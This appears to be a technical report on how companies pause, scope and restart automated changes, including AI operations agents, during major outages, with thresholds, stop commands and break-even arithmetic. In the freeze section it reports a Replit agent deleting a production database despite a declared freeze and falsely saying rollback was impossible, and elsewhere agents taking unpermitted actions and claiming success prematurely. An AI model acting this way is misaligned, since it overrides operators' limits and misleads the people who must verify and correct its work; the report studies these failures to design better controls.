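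Cluster API also checks whether a new failure belongs to the same series. By default, a failure more than an hour after the previous replacement does not count as a retry, so a machine that breaks every 70 minutes will never reach the limit. The trigger can go off by mistake when a company counts a mitigation as failed before it has had time to work, or when several unrelated faults affect the same machine.

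A limit on failed mitigations may not stop several agents soon enough if each agent keeps its own count. Suppose each must stop after three failures, and five agents are working on problems mistakenly triaged as five separate incidents. They can fail ten times in total, twice each, without any of them having to stop. If they were all changing the same database or cluster, the action gate could catch this by keeping a count for each database or cluster.

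### Loss of telemetry

When reports from many machines stop arriving at once, automation lacks the information it needs, whether or not the machines are working. Kubernetes gives a node that reports a problem the status "False" and one that stops reporting the status "Unknown". But the 55% threshold counts both, so reaching it doesn't show whether the machines or their connection failed. Cluster API lets a company set a different waiting time for each status, so the company could wait five minutes before replacing machines that report a fault and longer before replacing those that stop reporting.

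Eureka, a directory that programs use to find one another, normally removes a program when its heartbeats stop. In self-preservation mode, it stops removing programs because a network fault may have cut off some that are still running, as Baeldung explains.

According to DZone's *The Mystery of Eureka Self-Preservation*, Eureka enters self-preservation mode when the heartbeats received in the last minute fall below 85% of the expected number. Eureka expects one from each program every 30 seconds, so 100 programs should send 200 a minute, and the threshold is 170. If 16 programs stop sending them, only 168 arrive, so Eureka keeps all 100 programs in its directory. The mode can therefore begin within minutes, but while it lasts, other programs may keep contacting addresses where nothing is running.

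In a small fleet, one ordinary failure can trigger the suspension. Five programs should send ten heartbeats a minute, so losing one program leaves eight, below the threshold of 8.5. Abruptly shutting down many programs can also trigger it, even if the company did so on purpose.

A second source of information can help show whether the machines or the monitoring have failed. Google's Detectr system groups complaints from social media, customer support and forums to find outages that ordinary monitoring misses. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that engineers first learned of many outages mainly through Detectr. If 60% of a fleet went silent during a busy afternoon and customers reported nothing unusual, the monitoring would be more likely to have failed than the machines. This evidence comes late, however, because customers have to notice a problem and write about it.

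None of these triggers covers every kind of outage, so a company will probably want several. If any one of them can suspend automation, six triggers that each misfire once every 60 days would together cause a needless suspension about every ten days. Requiring two triggers to fire prevents most needless suspensions, but automation then keeps running until the slower one fires.

### Separate thresholds for stopping and restarting

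The automatic thresholds described above all use the same value in both directions.

| System | What it measures | When the safeguard begins | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes node controller | Unhealthy nodes in a zone | At 55% | Below 55% |
| Cluster API | Unhealthy machines | Above the company's limit | At or below the same limit |
| Envoy | Available servers | Below 50% | At 50% again |
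| Eureka | Heartbeats in the last minute | Below 85% of the expected number | Above the same level |

In an older version of Kubernetes, the node lifecycle controller works out a zone's state at each check from the current numbers alone, regardless of its previous state. *k8s驱逐篇(6)-kube-controller-manager驱逐-NodeLifecycleController源码分析*, a Chinese-language guide, reproduces the code.

With a single threshold, automation can switch on and off repeatedly while the measurement hovers around that value. A higher threshold for stopping and a lower one for restarting prevent this. Between the two, automation stays in its current state. In the example below, it stops when 55% of the machines are unhealthy and restarts when the share falls to 30%.

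| Unhealthy machines | Single threshold of 55% | Stop at 55%, restart at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Running | Running |
| 56% | Stopped | Stopped |
| 54% | Running | Stopped |
| 57% | Stopped | Stopped |
| 53% | Running | Stopped |
| 29% | Running | Running |

The single threshold switches automation four times, and the pair switches it twice. The difference matters most when automation itself changes the share of unhealthy machines. Moving programs to healthy machines may overload some of them, which pushes the unhealthy share above 55% and stops the moves. The overloaded machines then recover, the share drops to 54%, and the single threshold lets the moves begin again. With separate thresholds, the moves resume only when the share falls to 30%, which leaves enough healthy machines to take the extra work. If machines are normally 60% busy, the healthy ones would be about 86% busy after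 taking on all the work at a share of 30%. At 54%, the same work would require 130% of their capacity.

A wide gap between the thresholds for suspending and resuming automation can also leave it suspended indefinitely. Suppose automation resumes when the share of failed machines falls to 30%. If 35% have permanently failed and normally only the automation replaces them, it will stay suspended until someone repairs machines by hand or overrides the threshold. The company can avoid this by letting a few automated repairs continue at a slow rate during the suspension.

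A waiting period can also prevent rapid switching. The Kubernetes autoscaler, for example, adjusts the number of copies of a program every 15 seconds, but by default it will not go below the highest number it has recommended in the past five minutes. If it recommends 14 copies and then 9, it keeps 14 until the higher recommendation is five minutes old. It also makes no change when the measured load is within 10% of its target. A company could similarly stop automation at the first clear reading but restart it only after, say, ten minutes below the lower threshold.

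### Thresholds for AI agents are untested

No published study appears to have tested any of these triggers with AI agents. Google's gate, which automatically switches to human approval, comes closest, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not give the risk scores that trigger the switch.

The default limits on conventional automation do not automatically apply to agents. The 55% rule in Kubernetes, for example, slows only the node controller's evictions. An operations agent with permission to drain nodes could empty them much faster, and might decide that this would help if it found the controller running slowly during an outage. To prevent that, a company would have to apply the same fleet-health threshold to every agent's requests at its action gate.

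Existing benchmarks are too small to test such thresholds. The AIOpsLab tests of CoAgent, for example, ran on a single-machine cluster, where a threshold based on a share of the fleet makes no sense. A company could learn more by replaying its own records of past major outages to find out when each trigger would have fired and how many changes its automation had already made by then. It could also replay several ordinary months to count the false alarms.

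## Stopping automated changes and starting them again

An order to "stop all automation" is ambiguous. If it covers only operations agents, conventional automation will keep replacing servers. If it covers everything, it may also stop the program that renews security certificates, and a certificate that expires during the stop could cause a second outage. The order also leaves open whether a drain that has moved half its traffic should continue, pause or be reversed.

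A usable stop command settles these points. The example below is for an invented fault in a payment database.

| What the command specifies | Example |
|---|---|
| Agents and other software | All operations agents, and the automation that replaces servers |
| Resources | The payment database and every service that depends on it |
| Kinds of action | Restarts, rollbacks, drains and deletions, but not adding servers |
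| In-flight actions | Continue to the next safe stopping point |
| Issuer | The on-call engineer, at 10:05 |
| Expiry | 11:05, unless the incident commander renews it |

A narrow stop command lets useful repairs continue elsewhere, but engineers can write one only if they know roughly where the fault is. If they don't, they can start with a wide stop and narrow it later, as AWS did when it suspended its DNS automation in every region before it fully understood the race condition. Engineers also need to know what happens when each program stops. DynamoDB's existing addresses kept working without new plans, but if a program that deletes old log files stops for long, the disks fill up.

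Stopping automated changes should be easier than restarting them, because engineers can usually lift a needless stop within minutes, whereas a premature restart may bring the damage back. A company might let any on-call engineer stop the changes but let only the incident commander, the person in charge of the response, restart them. It could also let agents request a stop but never lift one.

Emergency powers are safer when they are narrow. tianpan.co (2026) describes a tool that can only restore an earlier version of an agent's instructions. An incident commander can use it without belonging to the team that normally deploys such changes, and each use alerts that team so it can review the decision afterwards. A stop button could work the same way and change only the agents' permissions.

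Stops may overlap. Suppose one engineer blocks all changes to the payment database and another blocks all restarts in the north zone, where the database runs. If the second engineer lifts the restart ban, agents still should not be able to restart the database. Each stop therefore needs its own record, and an action should stay blocked until no active stop covers it.

An expiry time keeps a forgotten stop from holding up routine repairs for days. But if every agent automatically regains full permission when the stop expires at 11:05, automation may restart in the middle of the outage. It is safer to warn the incident commander at 10:50 and, if nobody responds, let agents propose changes again but require a person to approve each one.

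### Google's Red Button

According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google's Red Button for catastrophic outages can pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' permission to act autonomously across the whole fleet.

These functions have different effects. Suppose an agent has drained half of the north cluster and is about to restart a database. Blocking new actions prevents the restart but may let the drain continue. Pausing in-flight actions stops the drain halfway but does not by itself prevent the restart. Withdrawing autonomous permission lets the agent request the restart, but an engineer has to approve it. Withdrawing permission suits an outage in which engineers still want the agents' proposals and have time to review them.

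Google built the button into its action gate, which already records the actions that the button could pause. The company requires agents' actions to be "highly interruptible", but its paper does not explain what state a paused action leaves behind and gives no example of engineers pressing the button. The paper describes the button as a control on agents, but every program that engineers suspended in the AWS outage was conventional automation, so a company would want a similar button for that too.

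Agents can usually keep investigating during a stop, because reading a log file doesn't change the system. Engineers may need this help more than usual, since they have to make the changes themselves. In a Google test, engineers were given an AI-generated hypothesis about an incident's cause, with no automatic repair, and the average time to mitigation fell by 10%. Google gives no separate figure for major outages.

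If AI Operator can't find the cause of an incident, or if the incident falls outside its safe limits, it passes the incident to an engineer and posts its whole investigation history. An agent that has just lost its write access could do the same.

Investigation can also cause harm, however. If 20 agents each send 50 queries a minute to an overloaded database, they add 1,000 queries a minute to its load. Some diagnostic commands also affect the system, such as one that freezes a program while copying its memory to disk. A stop command may therefore need to limit the query rate, and it should treat any command that interrupts a program as a change.

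### Finish, freeze or reverse

Engineers can let an action that is already under way finish, freeze it where it is, or reverse it. An immediate halt freezes everything, which is sometimes the worst of the three options.

Stopping an automated change partway can do more harm than letting it finish. For example, a company may keep a standby copy of its main database and switch to it if the main one has trouble. In a typical planned switch, called a failover, software closes the main database to new data, waits for the standby to catch up, opens the standby, and then directs other programs to it. If a stop command arrives just after the first step, neither copy accepts new data. Suppose an online shop takes 50 orders a second. A failover that finishes in 30 seconds interrupts 1,500 orders, but one that is stopped partway for 20 minutes interrupts 60,000.

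Reversing the failover is safe until the standby database accepts new orders, because the software can just reopen the main database. After the standby accepts orders, reversing would lose them unless someone first copied them to the main database, so finishing the failover is usually the better choice.

A half-finished rollout, in which 40 of 100 servers have received a new version of a program, is easier to freeze. Companies often update servers gradually, so the old and new versions normally have to work side by side. Freezing also keeps a faulty version from reaching the other 60 servers. But if the rollout software takes ten servers out of service at a time to update them, an immediate halt can leave the service ten servers short, so the software should finish the current group before it stops.

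Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that when AI tools produce many changes in quick succession, going back to the last good version may also remove security patches and repairs made since then. They recommend switching off only the faulty part of a program where possible. The stopped rollout may also have been a mitigation. If an agent was rolling back from a bad version to a good one, reversing that change reinstalls the bad version.

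For a traffic drain, the best choice depends on how much spare capacity the other clusters have. In the earlier example, three clusters can each carry 100 units of traffic and share a load of 180. An agent is draining the north cluster because of a network fault and has moved half of its 60 units, so north now carries 30 units and the other two carry 75 each. Freezing the drain overloads nothing but leaves a sixth of the traffic on the faulty cluster. Finishing it puts 90 units on each of the other two, which is within their capacity.

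Now suppose the south cluster fails at that moment. Finishing the drain would send all 180 units to the third cluster, which can carry only 100. Freezing the drain would leave 30 units on north and 150 on the third cluster, which is still too many. Reversing it would let north and the third cluster take 90 units each. If the network fault makes 10% of north's requests fail, reversing the drain would lose 9 units of traffic, compared with at least 80 if the drain finishes.

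| In-flight action | Finish | Freeze | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failover, with the main database closed | Brief interruption if the standby is healthy | No database accepts new data | Safe until the standby accepts new data |
| Rollout to 40 of 100 servers | Spreads the fault if the new version is bad | Usually safe if both versions can run together | May remove other repairs |
| Half-finished drain | Safe if the other clusters have room | Leaves some customers on the faulty cluster | Sends customers back to the faulty cluster |

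Before making a change, each tool can list the points where it is safe to stop. When a stop command arrives, the tool continues to the next one, or goes back to the previous one if that is safer. For a failover, those points are before the main database closes and after programs have moved to the standby. The tool also needs a time limit, because a failover may wait forever for a standby that has stopped responding. If the limit passes, an engineer has to choose whether to continue or go back.

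Reversing an action requires the preparation described earlier, such as saving a copy before a deletion. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends workflow software that supports compensating transactions, which are new steps that counteract completed ones. During a stop, the gate would have to allow these steps while blocking other new actions, or the agent could not return the system to a safe state.

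A frozen action may also hold resources that others need. The gate must keep the capacity reserved for a frozen drain, because someone may resume it. But if the frozen agent holds a lease on the database, engineers must be able to take over the lease, or the stop will lock them out too.

### A freeze the agent could ignore

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite a declared freeze. Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was testing the agent. According to Fortune (2025), he had put the system under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes to production. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

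Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts and the agent's replies to him, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central fact. He wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces that the agent had deleted data from the production database and that this "should never be possible". The agent said it had panicked, but that is much weaker evidence, because a language model can give a plausible explanation of its behaviour without having access to the real cause.

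The published accounts describe no technical barrier to the agent's changes, so the freeze seems to have been only an instruction. A model can misread an instruction, lose track of it in a long task, or conclude that the situation justifies an exception. A more capable model is not necessarily more obedient. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) describes how OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which, among other faults, the model proceeded with tasks without asking permission.

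Replit's main remedy was to separate development databases from production ones automatically. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying that the company had begun doing this to prevent such deletions "categorically". An agent that can reach only the development database can't delete the production one. Masad also promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes.

Operations agents need some access to production, so they can't be permanently separated from it. A company therefore has to be able to withdraw their write access while leaving their read access in place. It can do this through the credentials that agents use to log in and at the action gate. Restricting the credentials stops changes that bypass the gate, and the gate stops changes by agents whose credentials still allow them.

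Stopping the agents requires both short-lived credentials and a gate that can refuse their requests. The gate can refuse the next request immediately, but only if the request goes through it. An agent that bypasses the gate may still be able to make changes after its credential is cancelled, because some systems accept a temporary credential until it expires without checking for cancellation. Suppose ten agents each make a change every five minutes. If their credentials last an hour, they could make up to 120 more changes after the stop. With five-minute credentials, they could make about ten.

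Agents also need their own identities. If they log in with engineers' accounts, a company can't block the agents without blocking the engineers who have to repair an outage. Google gives its agents separate identities and also reserves some actions for people. Separate identities protect less if agents can find other credentials, as they could at PocketOS.

A company should still tell its agents about the stop to avoid pointless retries, but it should not rely on their reports of what they have done. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database, but he then recovered the data. After a stop, engineers should check the gate's records and the infrastructure to see which changes took effect.

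### Keeping the stop button out of the outage

Engineers can't issue a stop command if they can't log in. *Code Orange* (2025) describes this kind of problem during outages in November and December 2025 at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites. In both outages, Cloudflare's security systems kept staff from the tools they needed, and some internal systems had also failed. In November, many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that was down.

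Google already had a stop button when a faulty program disrupted its cloud services on 12 June 2025, but the button took time to work. According to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*, the fault was in a feature for checking usage quotas that Google had added two weeks earlier to a program called Service Control. This "red button" switched off only that feature and was not the later control for AI agents. According to Google's report, reproduced on the status page of the software company Ventrata, engineers knew the cause within ten minutes, had the switch ready to roll out after about 25, and finished the rollout within 40. A stop for operations agents would be far too slow if it took half an hour to reach every region.

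BTW Media reports that Google's first public notice came about an hour late because its status page depended on the systems that had failed.

A stop mechanism therefore needs its own login system, storage and network connection, separate from the services that agents repair. AWS advises companies to keep the state of automatic cutoffs in a fast data store that every agent can read. A stop command could use a similar store, but each gate would also need a local copy and a rule for when it can't reach the store. For example, the gate could allow only the short list of changes suggested earlier for a broken gate.

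An agent's permission could also work like a lease that a central service renews every 60 seconds. If engineers lose contact with the agent, its permission runs out within a minute. The drawback, as with EC2's leases, is that a fault in the renewal service can stop every automated repair in the company.

Engineers need emergency access of their own. AWS's *Implement break-glass procedures* recommends emergency accounts that can bypass normal controls in situations such as a failure of the login system or the automation itself. Cloudflare used to limit such access to a handful of people and few tools, but reports that it has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services. More people can now act in an emergency, but each extra account is a way around the action gate. A company therefore has to keep these credentials where agents can't read them and review every use.

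### Restarting in order

Before automation restarts, engineers should confirm that telemetry is complete and current. A chart that looks normal may be missing data from half the machines. If a logging system is 20 minutes behind, an agent using its data could restart a service that recovered 15 minutes ago. Engineers can check the time of the newest measurement from each zone and wait until the readings have been stable for a set period. They should also confirm that the original cause is gone, as AWS did before it restored automatic failover.

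The next step is to cancel every plan that agents made before or during the suspension. By the rough formula from the first section, a value that changes once an hour on average has a 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%, chance of having changed after two hours. A plan that relies on twenty such values almost certainly includes at least one that is outdated. For the same reason, engineers should also cancel their own unused approvals. The gate could enforce this by numbering each suspension and rejecting any plan that doesn't carry the latest number.

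Agents then have to reread the current state from the live system, not from their notes. They also need a list of the changes engineers made by hand, with the reasons. Otherwise, a cost agent might remove idle servers that an engineer added during the outage and wants to keep until the morning. A note on the servers with the engineer's name and a removal date would prevent this.

By now a backlog of repairs may be waiting, and clearing it at once can cause a new outage. Google's outage in June 2025 shows the risk, although it involved conventional programs. After engineers switched off the faulty feature, large numbers of Service Control copies restarted and overloaded the database they all relied on. The program had no randomised exponential backoff, a method in which each copy waits longer after each failed attempt, with the delays partly random so that the copies don't all retry together.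 Google had to limit the restarts, and full recovery in one of its largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

If B repairs are waiting, a new ones arrive each minute and the gate allows c a minute, the backlog clears in

B / (c − a) minutes.

If 300 repairs are waiting, two more arrive each minute and the gate allows five a minute, the backlog takes 100 minutes to clear. If the gate allows only two a minute, the backlog never clears. Raising the limit would speed this up, but so would removing repairs that are no longer needed, since many will be for problems that went away during the suspension. If triage checks the list first and removes 200 of the 300, the rest clear in about 33 minutes at the same rate.

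The first repairs can also serve as a test. AWS recommends that after an automatic cutoff, software retry the failed service at intervals, for example every 30 seconds, before normal use resumes. An action gate could likewise allow one repair and check its effect before allowing more. With many agents, the gate has to select which one goes first, or they may all start their tests at once.

Agents should regain permission for low-risk actions before high-risk ones. They could first be allowed to restart single copies of a program, since restarting one of ten normally removes at most a tenth of the program's capacity for a short time. Drains and rollbacks could follow, with an engineer approving each one until a period has passed without problems. Failovers and deletions should come last, because a mistake may lose data. A company can also resume automated changes in one region before the others,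 as AWS did with its repaired DNS software. This limits the damage if the fault is still there.

Each stage has to last long enough for harm to show. If an overloaded cluster takes 15 minutes to start failing, a 10-minute stage would end before the failures began. Engineers should decide beforehand which readings would make them stop the changes again, so they don't have to argue about it while customers are waiting.

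### Practising the stop and the restart

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* explains how a company should prepare to work without its agents. Each written procedure should include the steps people must take by hand, the credentials they need, and the conditions for returning to automation. AWS warns against storing the procedures in a system that depends on the agents' infrastructure, and recommends offline copies. It also warns against procedures that only one or two people can carry out.

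AWS recommends that staff talk through the procedures every quarter to find outdated references and missing steps, and carry them out twice a year in a test environment to find problems the talk-throughs missed. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* grades companies on a five-level scale, with talk-throughs at the third level and full drills at the fourth.

After smaller exercises, Cloudflare held a company-wide engineering drill of its emergency access on 7 April 2026, with more than 200 people. Cloudflare does not say how long they took to regain access or what went wrong, so it is unclear how much the drill helped.

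Practising manual work does not test whether a stop command leaves the system in a safe state. To test this, a company could start a failover in a test environment, issue the command just after the main database has closed, and measure how long it takes before either database accepts new data. The restart needs its own test with a realistic backlog, because a drill with three waiting repairs would not reveal what happens with 300. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) suggests, as a guess, that Google's overload would have been hard to find by testing because the system rarely runs in that state.

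## Weighing faster repair against the risk of further damage

Suspending automated changes during an outage blocks useful changes as well as harmful ones. Whether it shortens the outage depends on how often automated changes do harm, how long that harm lasts, and how much time the useful changes would have saved.

### A break-even rule

Suppose that an automated change ends an incident B minutes sooner than an engineer would if it helps, and prolongs the incident by H minutes if it does harm. If q is the probability of harm, the average saving is

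(1 − q)B − qH minutes.

The saving is negative, and suspension is better, when

q > B / (B + H).

If a helpful change saves 20 minutes and a harmful one adds 180, the break-even risk of harm is 20/200, or 10%. The average change saves ten minutes at a 5% risk and adds ten at a 15% risk.

Many changes neither help nor harm, such as a restart that leaves the fault in place. If a change helps with probability p and does harm with probability q, suspension is better when q/p exceeds B/H, which is one-ninth in this example. An agent that helps 45% of the time and does harm 5% of the time therefore only breaks even, although 5% is half the 10% limit.

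Minutes are also a crude measure, because a repair and a mistake may affect different numbers of customers. Suppose a drain would spare 1% of customers 20 minutes of trouble, but might overload a cluster and cut off 30% of customers for three hours. Weighting by customers lowers the break-even probability of an overload from 10% to less than 0.4%.

### Reversible changes can tolerate more risk

If someone can quickly undo a bad change, H is smaller and the company can accept a higher risk of harm. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) let a language model repair staged faults in a small social-network application. Of the rollbacks attempted, 55% succeeded when the model acted directly, compared with 90% when software first simulated each change and sent the risky ones to a person.

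Suppose a bad change adds 10 minutes if the rollback works and 180 if it fails. If 55% of rollbacks work, the average added time, H, is about 87 minutes and the break-even point is 19%. Raising the success rate to 90% cuts H to 27 minutes and raises the break-even point to 43%.

Some mistakes take far longer to repair. The founder of PocketOS was still restoring service 30 hours after an agent deleted its database. If a bad deletion adds 30 hours and a good one saves 20 minutes, deleting breaks even when about 1% of deletions are bad. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of reported failures of coding agents, reports data loss in 31.1% of its cases, which suggests that such losses are not rare once something has gone wrong. That is a share of failures, not of all the tasks agents attempted, so it is evidence about the harm a bad action does (H), not about how likely a bad action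 is (q).

A company needs a separate threshold for each kind of change. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares restarting a database with clearing a cache. Each might have a 70% chance of success, but on scales from 0 to 1, the restart scores 0.70 for how much of the system it could affect and 0.25 for how easily it can be reversed, while clearing the cache scores 0.10 and 0.98.

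Published reversibility scores are only a starting point. Cai and colleagues rate a configuration rollback at 0.90, a drain at 0.20 and a restart at 0.10, based on 30 recoveries they labelled by hand. The drain score is surprisingly low, since operators can often send the traffic back, and a company with plenty of spare capacity might reasonably score drains higher.

### Why an unfamiliar outage raises the risk

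No good public measurement of q exists for operations agents. The closest is Dai and colleagues' test on a train-booking application made up of 41 services. A language model acting without safety checks made a "false remediation" 21.4% of the time, compared with 18.3% for a fixed list of repairs. With limits on risk, the rate fell to 11.2%, but the software passed 36.5% of decisions to a person. These rates include repairs that failed without doing harm, so the share that did harm must be lower, perhaps much lower.

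Figures from a live network are more favourable. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair a major cloud provider's network. Malik reports that they resolve over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human help, act unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, and have caused no harm visible to customers. He works for Microsoft Azure Networking and gives no incident counts that would let others check these figures. If the figures are roughly right, suspending such routine repairs would usually lose more time than it saved.

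An agent is more likely to misdiagnose an unfamiliar outage. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark of staged failures, reports that agents repaired 68% to 89% of the faults they had diagnosed correctly. The success rate was 25 to 46 percentage points lower when the diagnosis was wrong. Agents often applied the usual remedy for a symptom without understanding its cause, and this sometimes worked.

A failed repair does not always cause harm. Suppose that a change causes harm 4% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 20% of the time after a wrong one. If the agent diagnoses 90% of routine incidents correctly, the overall probability of harm, q, is 5.6%. If it diagnoses only 40% of unfamiliar incidents correctly, with the same harm rates after correct and wrong diagnoses, q rises to 13.6%, above the 10% break-even point.

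The newest models still make mistakes of this kind. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of 20 realistic tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best result, 65%. Common failures included repairs that did not last, premature claims of success, and actions that the rules did not permit. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents on a continuous series of faults, which is closer to a major outage. The agents repaired almost nothing, and two of them aimed 46% and 47% of their actions at services with no current fault.

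A company can't easily measure q for major outages from its own records. If an agent's changes did harm 10% of the time, it would still have about a 5% chance of making 29 changes in a row without harm. The company would therefore need at least 29 changes, none of them harmful, to be reasonably confident that q was below 10%. An agent can make that many changes in a week of routine incidents, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform in an outage unlike any it has handled. For such an outage, the company has to assume a higher q than its records show.

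### Shared mistakes and human mistakes

The rule applies to one change at a time, so it leaves out the risk that several agents make the same mistake. Suppose ten agents each make one change, each change has a 5% chance of being harmful, and the service can survive up to four harmful changes at once. If the agents' errors are independent, the chance of five or more harmful changes is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten agents use the same model and the same faulty telemetry, they may all be wrong together. If their errors always coincide, the chance rises to 1 in 20. Both q and the average number of harmful changes are the same in the two cases.

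The rule also assumes that engineers make no mistakes of their own after a suspension. If an engineer's repair does harm with probability h, and a harmful one also adds H minutes, suspension is better only when

q > (B + hH) / (B + H).

With the earlier figures, a 5% risk of human error raises the break-even point from 10% to 14.5%, and a 10% risk raises it to 19%. Suspension is therefore less attractive when engineers are tired or out of practice.

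Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026), which covers data centres and other digital infrastructure, lists human error as a contributor to most outages. It reports that the most common form is failure to follow established procedures, and adds that more automation can bring its own problems. These findings do not give a value for h, because they count the outages in which people made mistakes but not the repairs that people carried out correctly.

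### What Google's repair times measure

Google has published two figures for how much AI shortens repairs. Both come from Papapanagiotou and colleagues, and neither measures automated changes.

AI-generated hypotheses about the causes of incidents reduced mean time to mitigation by 10% at Google. The tool reads monitoring data, logs, written procedures and records of similar incidents, then gives the on-call engineer one likely cause and suggests how to check it. Google measured the effect with A/B testing, comparing incidents handled with and without the tool, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from some other change at the company.

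The second figure, a reduction of roughly 44%, is for investigation dashboards, which assemble the relevant evidence for each incident and run checks written by different product teams. It applies only to "supported incidents", a term Google does not define. Google does not explain how it made the comparison, and the tool may support the incidents that are easiest to diagnose. The dashboards also let engineers start a repair directly from a written procedure, so some of the reduction may come from carrying out repairs faster.

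Engineers can keep using both tools while a suspension blocks automated changes, which affects the estimate of B. Suppose a mitigation takes 60 minutes without AI, 34 minutes when an engineer uses a dashboard, and 14 minutes when an agent does everything. If the dashboard remains available, a suspension adds 20 minutes, so B is 20. Using the 46-minute difference between the agent and working without AI, with H still at 180, would raise the rule's break-even point from 10% to 20% and make automation look much safer than it is.

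Malik reports that resolution times fell from hours to minutes, but he compares autonomous repair with a process driven by people. His figures therefore don't separate the time saved by faster diagnosis from the time saved by faster changes.

### The work that returns to people

The more work agents do, the more extra engineers a company needs when it suspends them. Suppose a company needs 40 mitigations an hour, and each would take an engineer 15 minutes. If agents carry out 36 of them, one engineer can handle the rest, but a full suspension raises the number needed to ten. If agents carry out only half, a suspension raises the number from five to ten.

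The break-even point also depends on how many engineers are available. If a repair would otherwise wait two hours for an engineer, a successful automated change saves 140 minutes instead of 20, which raises the break-even point from 10% to about 44%. A company with one engineer on call may therefore be right to keep automation running at a level of risk at which a larger company would stop it.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how this problem affects human operators in factories and aircraft. Designers automate the easy tasks and leave people with whatever they could not automate. The operators then get little practice, so even experienced ones may have lost their skill by the time the system fails. When it does fail, something unusual is probably wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual and less other work.

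Operators also need time to understand what the system is doing. Bainbridge notes that some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An engineer who takes over during an outage has no such time to prepare. If it takes 15 minutes to find out what the agents have changed, the engineer must either delay the repair or act on very little information.

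Bainbridge recommends regular practice, either by controlling the real process for part of each shift or by using a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than responses to particular faults. The most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because it gives people the fewest chances to learn on the job.

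Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue, by contrast, that as AI takes over routine mitigation, trying to "artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive". They say engineers should instead define the limits within which agents work, check the examples used to evaluate them, and oversee their behaviour. There is a good case for this, because Google expects AI to produce several times as much code and could not hire enough engineers to repair every resulting fault by hand. Practising thousands of routine restarts would also take time away from making the system safer.

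But Google's design still relies on people to handle unfamiliar incidents and to take over after someone presses the Red Button. Google's claim would be easier to defend if its agents could already handle every kind of incident. In Google's companion article, Malesevic and Heiser partly qualify the claim by requiring plans for AI failure. The two positions are compatible if Google's staff stop practising routine repairs but keep practising diagnosis, emergency access and the few manual changes that a suspension would require.

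### Evidence that skills decline

Incident reports support Bainbridge's point that automated systems still need people, but they don't directly support the point about loss of skill. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) examines 189 incidents involving automation, drawn from the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 software incident reports. People had to intervene to resolve 75% of the 189 incidents. The reports predate widespread use of operations agents. Companies also rarely write a report when automation repairs a fault on its own, so the share of all faults that need a person is probably much lower than 75%.

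Reed, an incident manager at the financial company Chime, gives a more recent example in the talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*. During one incident, engineers used AI to translate part of a program into Go, a programming language they did not know well. They had trouble reviewing the result, and it caused a second incident. Reed estimates that this made the original incident two to three times as long, though he acknowledges that he can't prove it. The AI let these engineers make a change they could not check because they had never learned the necessary skill, rather than because they had lost it.

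The best direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found only one study that measured this loss. Nineteen experienced doctors in Poland performed colonoscopies without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. They found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients could explain some of the difference. Diagnosing a network fault is a different skill from spotting a growth on a screen. Still, a decline within three months would be a reason to hold drills more often than twice a year.

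### Full suspension, partial suspension and human approval

A company can restrict automation in several ways without stopping all of it.

| Restriction | Speed of repair | Remaining risk | Work for engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all automated changes | Slowest | Human error and faults left unrepaired | Every repair |
| Stop changes in one region or service | Normal elsewhere | The fault may spread to areas still under automation | Repairs in the affected area |
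| Require human approval | Depends on the queue for review | Engineers may approve harmful changes | A review of every proposal |
| Allow only a short list of actions | Fast for actions on the list | A listed action may be unsafe in this outage | Every other repair |

Full suspension is most useful when the agents or their data may be part of the problem, for example when telemetry is wrong across the whole fleet or several agents are undoing each other's work. It suits companies that have enough practised engineers and whose services can run for a while without changes. It is a poor choice for a service that needs constant adjustment, such as one whose traffic doubles every morning, unless engineers can add capacity by hand.

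Stopping changes in only one region or service works better when engineers know where the fault is. The regions must also be independent, since a bad update or a shared database can affect all of them. Suppose a wider suspension would delay repairs in the other regions by a total of 90 minutes, but would prevent 900 minutes of outage if the fault reached them. Extending the suspension is then worthwhile if the chance of the fault spreading is above 10%. AWS faced the risk of a fault spreading in October 2025, when it stopped its DNS automation in every region.

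Human approval can make a risky agent useful, but only if reviewers catch enough of its mistakes. Suppose q is 15%, so the average change loses ten minutes without review. If each proposal waits five minutes for review and reviewers reject 70% of the harmful ones, the average change saves about four minutes. If they reject only 30%, it loses about seven, and suspending the agent entirely would be better. These figures assume that reviewers never reject a helpful change.

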